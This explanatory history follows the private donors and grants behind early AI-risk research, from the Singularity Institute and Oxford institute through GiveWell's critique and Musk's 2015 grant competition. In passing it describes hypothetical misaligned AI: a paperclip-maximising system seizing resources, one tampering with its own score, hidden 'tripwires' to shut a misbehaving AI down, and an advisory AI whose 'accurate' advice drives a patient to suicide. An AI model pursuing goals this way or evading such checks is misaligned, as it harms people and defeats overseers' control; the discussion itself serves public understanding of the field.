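# Private funders of AI-risk research before governments engaged, 2005 to 2023

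## AI-risk research in 2005 and the claim about philanthropy

Between 2005 and 2023, private donors paid for much of the research on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. The early donors were individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, began building a larger programme. In November 2023 the UK and US governments announced AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks.

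Philanthropists have long maintained that they can take risks that governments and companies will not. AI risk appears to support this claim strongly, because a few donors funded work on an odd subject for years before governments became involved. Whether it does depends on what the donors were paying for and what would have happened without them.

### What AI-risk research studies

AI-risk research is technical, strategic or policy work meant to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The best-known illustration of the risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 investigation of the field by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, retells it. The designers of an AI that manages production in a factory give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A system of modest ability would simply run the factory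 well. A vastly more capable one could work out that more metal, energy and land mean more paperclips, and its goal sets no limit on how many to make. It converts the Earth into paperclips, and then ever larger parts of the universe.

The AI in this story pursues exactly the goal its designers gave it, but the goal is wrong because they left out nearly everything they cared about.

Bostrom's scenario is a deliberate simplification, and Open Philanthropy called the argument behind it "highly speculative". The danger would be real only if AI became very capable across many domains and worked as an agent, choosing actions by their predicted consequences. In 2015 nobody knew when or whether that would happen. A flawed system might also fail harmlessly, for instance by tampering with its own score instead of seizing resources. Open Philanthropy still judged the risk plausible and the stakes large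 enough to justify preparing for it.

Two scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested computer science research that could help prepare for AI risks. They proposed work on systems that learn values instead of having programmers write them in by hand, that can tell when they are likely to be wrong, that make decisions people can follow, and that stay reliable when circumstances change. Deliberate misuse was a separate worry. States might use AI for weapons or social control, and Amodei thought AI's effect on the balance of power between countries might be among the most serious and least studied dangers.

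Many researchers work on reliability, verification, transparency or robustness with no catastrophe in mind. Such work, like proving that a piece of control software meets its specification, is *adjacent research*, and only a broad count of the field would include it. Here, "AI-risk research" without further label means the narrow kind, which excludes adjacent research. Moving that boundary can make the same field look underfunded or well funded.

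### Why the story starts in 2005

The oldest organisation in AI-risk research, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the change of mind came between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem.

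So the institute had turned to studying the dangers of AI before 2005, but it still officially aimed to build one. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings through 2006 listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

The institute's location and its access to money did change in 2005. In February it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In December Thiel led a *matching challenge*, a fundraising drive in which a large donor promises to match small gifts up to a limit. The limit was $100,000, and the drive reached it by February 2006.

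The other early centre was at Oxford. James Martin, a philanthropist planning to fund future-oriented research, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts how Bostrom heard of the plan from a colleague and made his case to the university's development office. Institute lore adds that Bostrom sat beside Martin at a donors' dinner, though the details are hazy after twenty years. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which began with a three-year term, according to its *FHI Final Report*. The institute studied humanity's prospects in general, so only some of its spending counts as funding for AI-risk research. If the *Asterisk* account is right, Bostrom spotted the neglected subject himself and then looked for a donor.

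Both organizations were still small nearly a decade later. Open Philanthropy put the Oxford institute's 2013 budget at about £700,000, or roughly $1 million, and recorded $1,237,557 in contributions to MIRI for 2014.

### Reich's discovery argument

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich gave the strongest version of the claim that philanthropy pioneers neglected fields. But he also argues that a large gift for a public purpose is an exercise of power by someone citizens cannot vote out. The 2024 entry on philanthropy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Reich wrote with two colleagues, describes big philanthropy as "a plutocratic element in a democratic setting". He asks what, if anything, could make such an element legitimate.

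Reich's answer is that the lack of accountability can be useful. A company that waits thirty years for a return will lose its investors, and probably its customers too. A politician may lose office for spending public money on something that fails in public or produces results only after the next election. A foundation answers to neither customers nor voters, so it can wait for results and risk failure. In a 2013 essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), Reich wrote that foundations can take risks "we should not routinely expect to see in the commercial or state sector". He calls this the *discovery argument*. Under a separate pluralism argument, many givers with different tastes reduce the government's control over what counts as a public good. Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, a page on the book from the research centre Reich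 helped to direct, assigns the pluralism role to mass giving and the discovery role to foundations.

The second half of Reich's argument concerns what happens after the bet. Reich told Charles Keidan, the editor of *Alliance* magazine, that philanthropists "always have to seek an exit strategy", because their assets are small next to those of the state and the market. His model is Andrew Carnegie, who paid to start public libraries but never offered to run them for ever. Once the libraries proved popular, public money supported them. Occasionally the market takes over instead, as when for-profit banks adopted micro-lending after donors had pioneered it. A donor who makes a long, risky bet but never submits the result to public judgement has therefore met only half of Reich's standard.

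AI risk suits this argument almost too well, since the book's last chapter, which Reich wrote with Chiara Cordelli, gives foundations the task of addressing dangers that might not materialise for decades, as the historian Benjamin Soskis notes in his review. But Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy, Democratic Scrutiny, and Time*, also worried that any mega-donor could use discovery as a loophole, and asked whether Jeff Bezos's billions for space exploration would qualify. He wanted judgements on particular gifts in their circumstances. Reich (2018), in *Rob Reich Responds*, conceded the point, acknowledging that the book offers no detailed verdict on any current donor, and hoped others would join in the work.

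Reich also doesn't believe that foundations usually behave this well. He told Keidan that philanthropists' decisions "far too frequently" tend to undermine democracy. He doesn't count the successes, and his favourite example is about a century old. His argument describes what foundations are free to do and ought to do, not what they actually do. *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, the closing reply in a 2013 Boston Review forum on his essay, gives one reason they fall short: a foundation that worries about its reputation will be less willing to take risks.

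Applying the argument to AI raises two further complications. *Perpetual Giving Machines*, another contribution to the Boston Review forum, links the patience of foundations to their long lives, since 90 per cent of American foundations have no expiry date. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were individuals giving away their own money, and an individual donor's patience lasts only as long as that person's interest. The money for a risky experiment also need not come from the rich, because many small donors can pool their gifts without letting one of them decide what to fund. Thiel's challenge partly worked this way, since other people had to give $100,000 for him to match it in full.

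Reich's curriculum vitae lists a period as senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025, beginning six years after *Just Giving* came out (Reich, 2026).

### Four questions for the record

Applied to AI risk, the claim comes apart into four questions on which grants, budgets and dates can throw some light:

1. Was the field neglected?
2. Was private money there first?
3. Did that money cause work that would not otherwise have happened, or not so soon?
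4. Was the work worth having, and did public bodies take it up?

A field is *neglected* when it receives much less money and labour than its importance would justify. Low spending is fairly easy to show, but importance is harder to establish. Someone who thinks the paperclip story is a fantasy could argue that a field with two institutes on $1 million a year each should have received nothing. Defining the field to include more adjacent research also makes it look less neglected.

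In 2015, Open Philanthropy found very little dedicated work on the risks of AI, and very little of that came from people with expertise in machine learning. Yet when the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to compete for grants funded by Musk that year, it received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Perhaps hundreds of researchers had been waiting for funding, which would suggest that the field was badly short of money. Or perhaps many of them could describe their existing work as AI-risk research, in which case a good part of the work was already being done under other names.

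Once the boundary of the field is settled, who funded it first is mainly a question of dates. Both early institutes clearly had private funding. But being first does not show that a donor caused anything, since a donor can start funding a field one year before a government that would have funded it anyway.

*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the gift. Suppose a donor funds a piece of research in 2010. If nobody else would ever have done it, the whole result is additional. If a public agency would have funded the same research in 2016, the gift produced the result six years earlier. If the researcher would have done it in 2010 on a university salary, the gift added almost nothing. Additionality is the hardest of the questions to answer because the grant record looks identical in all three cases.

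In 2015, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that early efforts might prove "redundant or comparably inefficient". It wrote that the largest risks were probably still at least a couple of decades away, and that others might do the most important work once the danger was nearer and easier to understand. It gave three replies. The danger might arrive sooner, since in one survey many AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. A mature research effort might also need years to grow, so someone would have to start before the need was obvious. And shaping the field early could have effects decades later. The last two replies are a case for *field-building*, spending meant to increase the number, skill and standing of people in a field rather than to buy one result. Both are reasonable, but they are predictions. They hold only if the people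 and methods that early money paid for were ready when companies and governments needed them, and if later money could not have produced them just as fast.

Work that would not have happened without a donor's money can still be worthless. In 2001 the Singularity Institute started Flare, a programming language for building AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. Probably no one else would have built Flare, but that did not make it useful. The institute, now called MIRI, judges its larger programme much more harshly. It credits itself with a central role in building the field, but says that its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time. A donor could accept both statements and conclude that the money helped create a field that then failed to achieve its purpose.

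Public adoption, which Reich treats as democratic approval, is also hard to interpret. It is strong evidence if officials examined the work and found it good, but weaker if the same donors also paid for the people advising those officials, because adoption might then reflect the donors' influence more than the quality of the research. Governments can also ignore good work for years. If only the answers about neglect and timing turn out to be yes, the record shows that some rich people funded the research early, but Reich's argument also depends on a yes to the other two questions.

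### Timeline, 2005 to 2023

The sums for grants to MIRI in these entries come from Timelines Wiki.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves to the San Francisco Bay Area. Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with part of James Martin's gift. |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Peter Thiel's matching challenge for the Singularity Institute reaches its $100,000 limit. |
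| 2011–2012 | The charity evaluator GiveWell holds talks with the Singularity Institute and with Jaan Tallinn. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky publishes a critique of the institute in 2012. |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). |
| 2014 | Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others found the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
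| 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. Elon Musk gives $10 million for an open grant competition. Open Philanthropy publishes its investigation of the field. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $500,000. Stuart Russell and colleagues found the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $3.75 million. |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $7.7 million over two years. |
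| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of AI professors and other public figures, including leaders of major AI companies, sign it. |
| November 2023 | The UK and the US announce government AI safety institutes. |

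## Gifts from individual donors: Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and the first institutes

In its early years in California, the Singularity Institute was small enough for one donor to provide much of its funding. In February 2011 its staff described their finances to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wanted to know what to tell people thinking of donating. According to Karnofsky's (2011) interview notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, or between 36 and 50 per cent.

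Most of the money went to staff and visiting fellows. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the institute's president Michael Vassar $60,000, its chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Thiel's gift would have covered all four salaries. Visiting fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. Together, the fellows cost about $15,000 a month.

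An institute of this size was financially fragile. It took in $631,794 in 2009, by Willey's account, and that November it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. According to Timelines Wiki, Willey herself found the discrepancy two months after joining as an intern. The institute later recovered some of the money through legal action. By comparison, MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

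### How the matching challenges worked

Thiel's $100,000 challenge, which ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, matched gifts to the institute dollar for dollar. Donors used up the full match, so the drive raised $200,000, the figure in Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011). Accounts of these drives often differ by a factor of two, depending on whether the writer counts the match. The institute's previous drive, in 2004, had raised $35,000 in three months.

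The institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford. Thiel joined its board of advisers six days before the drive closed. In May he moderated the conference, the first Singularity Summit, before an audience of about 1,300. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke. Some of the first money from Thiel and the small donors therefore went toward making the subject better known.

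A larger drive followed in May 2007, with a target of $400,000 and Thiel again the named backer. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a matching donor who had pledged $200,000 and promised $50,000 more if supporters matched half the challenge in the first 45 days.

It is uncertain how much the drive raised. Two supporters, neither working from records, agreed that it had missed its target. One recalled four years later that it had not reached halfway by the deadline, and guessed that the disappointment had reduced Thiel's later giving. The other remembered a total of about $270,000. Both could be right if that total included the match, since gifts would then have been about $135,000, well short of half of $400,000.

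| Drive | Who matched | Size |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel | Match of up to $100,000 |
| 2007 | Thiel and other donors | $400,000 challenge |
| Ended February 2010 | Several donors | $100,000 goal |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans | Match of up to $125,000 |
| Summer 2011 | About twenty donors | Match of up to $125,000 |

The drive that ended in February 2010 met its goal on the last day, according to donors' comments on *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*. Ten months later Tallinn and Evans matched gifts dollar for dollar. By the summer of 2011 the institute no longer needed a single rich man to back its fundraising. Its matching donors included Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder; the start-up Quixey; and someone who went by Clippy, a joking reference to the paperclip story.

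Matching gifts raise the question of additionality, or whether the donor would have given the money anyway. During the 2011 drive, a sceptical supporter asked whether the matching donors would simply donate their money at the end if nobody else gave. One donor replied that if the drive reached only 80 per cent of its target, he would give 80 per cent of his $1,100 and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. Few donors are that specific about their plans. If Thiel would have given his $100,000 in 2006 anyway, the match was a form of advertising, and each small donor's $50 brought in only $50.

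Small gifts also helped charities qualify as public charities, which US law treats more generously than private foundations. A charity that lives on donations normally needs at least a third of its support, measured over several years, to come from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support. A charity with a public share between 10 per cent and a third can sometimes keep its status if it makes its case on other grounds.

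Suppose a charity receives $1.5 million from one patron over the period and $500,000 in gifts too small to reach the cap. Only $40,000 of the patron's money counts as public support, so the public share is $540,000 out of $2 million, or 27 per cent, which is below the required third. Another large gift from the patron would lower the share further, while about $185,000 more in small gifts would raise it to a third. The Singularity Institute told supporters that it was running short of public support and that their small donations allowed it to accept more from its major donors. A $50 gift therefore helped the institute even if it didn't affect how much Thiel wanted to give.

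### What Thiel thought he was buying

The Thiel Foundation gave the institute $1,627,000 in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026. The November 2021 version of the list gave the same total and placed the foundation among past contributors, meaning donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. The foundation's giving had therefore effectively ended by the close of 2014.

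The purpose of the money is less obvious. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* describes the 2007 drive as funding for a long-term research programme on "safe, stable self-improving systems". The institute had just adopted a mission of developing such systems itself. Donors could have understood the programme correctly and supported it either because they wanted AI to arrive safely or because they wanted it to arrive soon.

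At an event in San Francisco in December 2010, Thiel explained how he chose causes to about two hundred wealthy guests and offered to match their gifts to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per guest for each one. The eight included the Singularity Institute, along with groups that wanted to reverse ageing, build independent cities at sea and sequence genomes more cheaply. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports that he distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy what already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. He argued that anything intensive would look weird, because nobody had done it before.

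That is a good argument for funding neglected subjects, and it resembles Reich's, but it is also an argument for technological progress, with nothing in it about catastrophe. The institute's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers, but he found no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at its summits, he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was good in general, while the institute thought that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky wondered whether the two men gave because of the Summit, or to increase interest in ambitious technology.

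Thiel later said something similar in a 2022 talk at Stanford. He recalled that the institute had set out to build a powerful AI and make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he realised that its people no longer seemed to be working very hard on building one and had become pessimistic about where AI would lead. He said they had gone from transhumanists, who want technology to transform human life, to Luddites.

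Thiel was recalling this after he had become a public critic of the AI safety movement, but the date roughly matches the contributor list, and the motive fits what he said in 2010. He also put $500,000 into MetaMed, a personalised medicine company that Vassar left the institute to start in 2012, which suggests that he was backing ambitious people as much as a particular theory of AI risk. He may never have accepted the reason for the research he funded early on. He was probably paying for AI that would be both powerful and safe, and he lost interest when the people he funded started to treat those goals as conflicting.

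### Jaan Tallinn's search for a rebuttal

The argument about danger persuaded Tallinn. He came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and arranged to meet him. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn then spent several days searching the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found no one and became a donor.

Tallinn explained his reasons to Karnofsky in a May 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published in paraphrase with their emails. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, who tries whatever might save him without asking whether it is the most efficient use of his time. He thought doing nothing was much worse, even if it was too early to build useful safety tools.

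Tallinn said that he had limited knowledge of the institute's research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to produce practical tools, such as "tripwires" that would stay hidden from a powerful AI and shut it down if it began to misbehave. He had met the staff and vouched for them as a programmer. He could think of only two to five research groups anywhere that took the danger seriously.

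Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, was unconvinced. Tallinn had said the work felt like defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, in which case the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he did not expect them to apply to whatever actually happened.

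Tallinn also said that the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing. Its staff had told Karnofsky much the same in February, saying they had no immediate plans for more money, though a full project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. So at the beginning of 2011, the best-known organisation in a field that everyone involved regarded as neglected was short of people who could do the research more than it was short of money. Arguably, it also lacked a clear idea of what the research was.

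Tallinn kept giving to MIRI, which listed his total as $1,085,447 in November 2021, about two-thirds of Thiel's, and as $1,631,447 by April 2026. For recent contributors, including Tallinn, MIRI's totals include "matching funds leveraged", which is money other people gave to match the donor's gifts, so the same dollars may also be counted under another donor's name. MIRI does not attach this note to its past contributors, so it is unclear whether Thiel's total also includes matching funds. Both totals are best read as upper limits on what the two men gave MIRI directly. They leave out money that went by other routes, including $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn later set up to let other people choose grants, and both men's early investments in the AI company DeepMind.

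### GiveWell declines to recommend the institute

Karnofsky refused because he didn't believe the Singularity Institute was a good place to put money, but he took the subject seriously. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had written that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that this hardly mattered. If the survival of humanity was at stake, they argued, even a minuscule chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", a name for the trick of getting someone to hand over money by describing an enormous and very unlikely reward. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate. But he had no sense of the institute's chances except that they seemed very low, and he thought it foolish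 to let the size of the imagined payoff settle the matter. The institute's staff agreed that it should not, so the decision depended on the quality of the institute and its arguments.

Karnofsky published his verdict, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012 on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the reasoning. The post centers on three objections to the institute's plan.

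The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give a superhuman AI a "Friendly" goal, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had a formal argument that its AI was safe, that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and that the institute then switched the AI on. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. The proof might contain an error, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world in ways that became apparent only after it had begun to change things. Cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice in proving systems secure. Karnofsky also argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this one allowed for no experiments.

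Karnofsky next objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of program, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. An *agent* would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Nearly all software separates calculation from action, so he saw no reason why a superhuman AI could not also run as a tool, giving advice and leaving people to decide. Such a tool might even help people work out how to make agents safe, which would make the institute's earlier theory redundant. He complained that he could find practically nothing the institute had published on the idea.

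Karnofsky also thought that the institute's picture of the future was far too specific. He thought its theory would be useful only if AI jumped suddenly to superhuman ability, in a form to which the theory applied. He considered it more likely that people would first build many narrower systems that changed the world, or how they thought about AI, so much that work done in 2012 would be irrelevant. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. In his conversation with Tallinn, he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

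So he thought the institute's research would most likely have no effect. If it did have one, he expected it to increase the danger, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents and launch them based on a theory.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were blunter. He found few impressive endorsements and few publications. The goals in the institute's strategic plan were either trivial, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational but had achieved little to show it, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He also considered the 2009 theft, equal to more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget, a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

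Karnofsky concluded that, given the institute's finances at the time, "withholding funds from SI is likely better for its mission than donating to it". He qualified this by saying that the case for the institute having some money was stronger than the case for its having as much as it did. He hoped that the post would bring out arguments that changed his mind or push the institute to improve. If it did neither, the institute's supporters might take their money elsewhere, which he thought would also serve the mission. Donors who cared about AI risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets the giver choose the recipient later.

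Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism before publication and told him that his complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He acknowledged that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, had not tried very hard to get them.

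He kept his position on tools and agents. He argued that a machine that only gives advice still has to understand what its user wants and predict what its advice will do, so building one safely would take the same specialists that the institute hoped to recruit. Tools would also keep people safe only if everyone chose to build them, and there would be a strong incentive to build an agent because agents are more powerful. Even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Tallinn had made the related point in 2011 that someone could turn an adviser into an agent by attaching a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step.

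In a separate reply, Yudkowsky disputed the idea that advice is harmless. Suppose a patient asks a machine that only gives advice for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and its designers have rewarded it for accurate predictions. It tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. "Just make suggestions" sounds like a safety rule in English, but a programmer would still have to turn it into mathematics, and Yudkowsky expected the same problem to recur at that stage. He also denied that most software waits for human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to check them.

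These replies seriously weaken the case for tools as a general solution, but they do less to answer Karnofsky's doubts about the institute itself. Even if safe AI requires specialists, the institute's researchers may not have been the right ones, or may not have been making progress. Muehlhauser answered the objection that the institute was planning for too specific a future by saying that its researchers would not commit to one theory and would become expert in which kinds of work were likely to stay relevant. That made the plan more flexible, but also harder for outsiders to check.

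Karnofsky wanted to see achievements before recommending a donation. Muehlhauser explained that the institute had mostly built a movement because it had never had the means to do the research. A serious team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough interested people to recruit from. Muehlhauser therefore needed money to produce the achievements that Karnofsky wanted to see first. An evaluator with published standards has trouble resolving this impasse, but a rich individual can simply donate, as Thiel and Tallinn had been doing. Reich values this freedom in his discovery argument.

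But the same freedom had a drawback. After more than six years of Thiel's support, the institute still had no audited accounts, no clear research agenda and few papers, and his donations had not depended on any of these. Criticism that came without funding seems to have improved the institute's habits more than his donations did. Commenters under Muehlhauser's reply pressed him about the accounts, and he told them that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant would be willing to audit the books. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists an independent accountant's review for every year from 2012 to 2015 and a full audit for every year from 2016 to 2024. Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky wrote his post, so the post does not deserve all the credit. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the field's importance and directed far more money to it than Thiel or Tallinn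 had given the institute.

### The university route

Donors who wanted academic standing for the subject could fund a university instead. Muehlhauser described Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a complement to his own Singularity Institute. The Oxford institute offered peer-reviewed papers, academic books and the credibility of the university's name, while the Singularity Institute could try less conventional things, such as recruiting mathematicians with the help of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

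James Martin's 2005 gift paid for the Oxford institute's start, but it was not directly intended for AI-risk research. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the institute had concentrated on AI risk "for the past 9 months" and planned to continue for at least another year. If so, it made AI its main subject only around the end of 2011, six years after it opened, although Bostrom had been thinking and speaking about AI throughout. Martin had funded a philosopher with wide interests and considerable freedom, and those interests led him to AI. A European public funder gave Bostrom a grant later still.

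Tallinn provided the first money at Cambridge. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at the university. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price was struck by hearing this from an engineer who had helped to build Skype, and introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society. In 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with roughly $200,000 from Tallinn. The centre also studies engineered diseases, climate change and other dangers, so, as at Oxford, only part of its spending goes to AI-risk research.

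The largest founding grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity endowed by the soap manufacturer William Lever, which had no personal stake in the subject. In 2015 it awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant was worth about $15 million at the time, roughly nine times the Thiel Foundation's listed total for the Singularity Institute. The centre studies the effects of AI in general, including its ethics and its place in society, and much of that work is only adjacent to AI-risk research or outside the field altogether.

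The trust chose the centre under a scheme open to British universities in any discipline. By 2015, a conventional research funder would pay for work on the future of AI if respectable academics asked for it. Price became the new centre's academic director. He might never have worked on the subject without the taxi ride and Tallinn's seed money. If so, a gift of about $200,000 helped to bring in one about seventy-five times as large. Somebody else might also have applied for the Leverhulme money within a year or two, since *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and AI was by then in the news.

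## An open grant competition: the Future of Life Institute in 2015

The Leverhulme money went to a single centre. Also in 2015, researchers anywhere in the world could compete for AI safety grants for the first time. Elon Musk provided most of the money for these grants, but he pledged it after a conference that Tallinn had paid for.

### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's pledge

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old, brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on the future of AI. Tallinn, one of its founders, paid for the whole meeting, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute spent $2.9 million that year, of which only about 5 per cent, or $145,000, went on conferences, chiefly this one.

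The conference led to an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer paper on research priorities that suggested questions to work on. More than 8,600 people signed the letter, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. It was easy to sign because people could agree that computers should do what people want without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. The signatures gave the subject a respectability that the Singularity Institute had never been able to give it. But a programme with such a broad aim would also attract a lot of research that was only adjacent to AI risk.

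Musk attended the conference and soon afterwards pledged $10 million for a research programme. In the announcement (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015), he gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

If Musk meant this literally, Tallinn's conference helped to bring in nearly seventy times what it cost. But Musk was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, as the centre pointed out when it welcomed the gift (CSER, 2015). He might well have funded the field without going to Puerto Rico, though perhaps not through an open competition for academics.

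### From 300 applications to 37 grants

On 22 January the institute issued a *request for proposals*, a public call in which researchers compete for grants on a stated subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) shows a tight schedule. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae. Nearly 300 applied, requesting $105 million in total. After a first round of expert review, the institute invited the best applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. The institute announced 37 winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the grants totalled about one-fifteenth of the amount originally requested.

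Thiel and Tallinn had backed people they knew. Musk chose the subject and the amount but let reviewers choose the projects. The institute told applicants that its first-round reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some people from industry.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required reviewers to judge how much good each project would do per dollar. Projects also had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. Daniel Dewey, who ran the grants for the institute, explained the difference to Fortune by comparing two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one who tries to make the reactor more efficient and another who makes sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

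The institute gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable. Work on near-term problems could also qualify if the solutions were likely to be important first steps towards solving long-term ones. This condition was lenient, because almost anyone working on reliable software could argue that their work met it.

The institute also wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone. It wrote in its call that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. Finalists had to list all their current and pending funding, so reviewers could at least see who else was paying them.

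The Future of Life Institute has given the total for its 2015 grants as $7.1 million and, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. The 37 awards in its annual report add up to $6,704,830. Thirty-two funded research projects, with an average grant of about $149,000, four funded conferences and education, and one funded a research centre.

### What the winners proposed to do

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received the largest project grant, $342,727. He wanted AI systems to learn what people value by watching what they do. But people often fail to get what they want. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives cancer as an example. Humanity has not cured it, but a machine should not conclude that people don't mind it. The machine would have to allow for the limits on human ability before inferring what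 people want. Russell also planned to study how a machine should divide its time between thinking about the right action and taking it.

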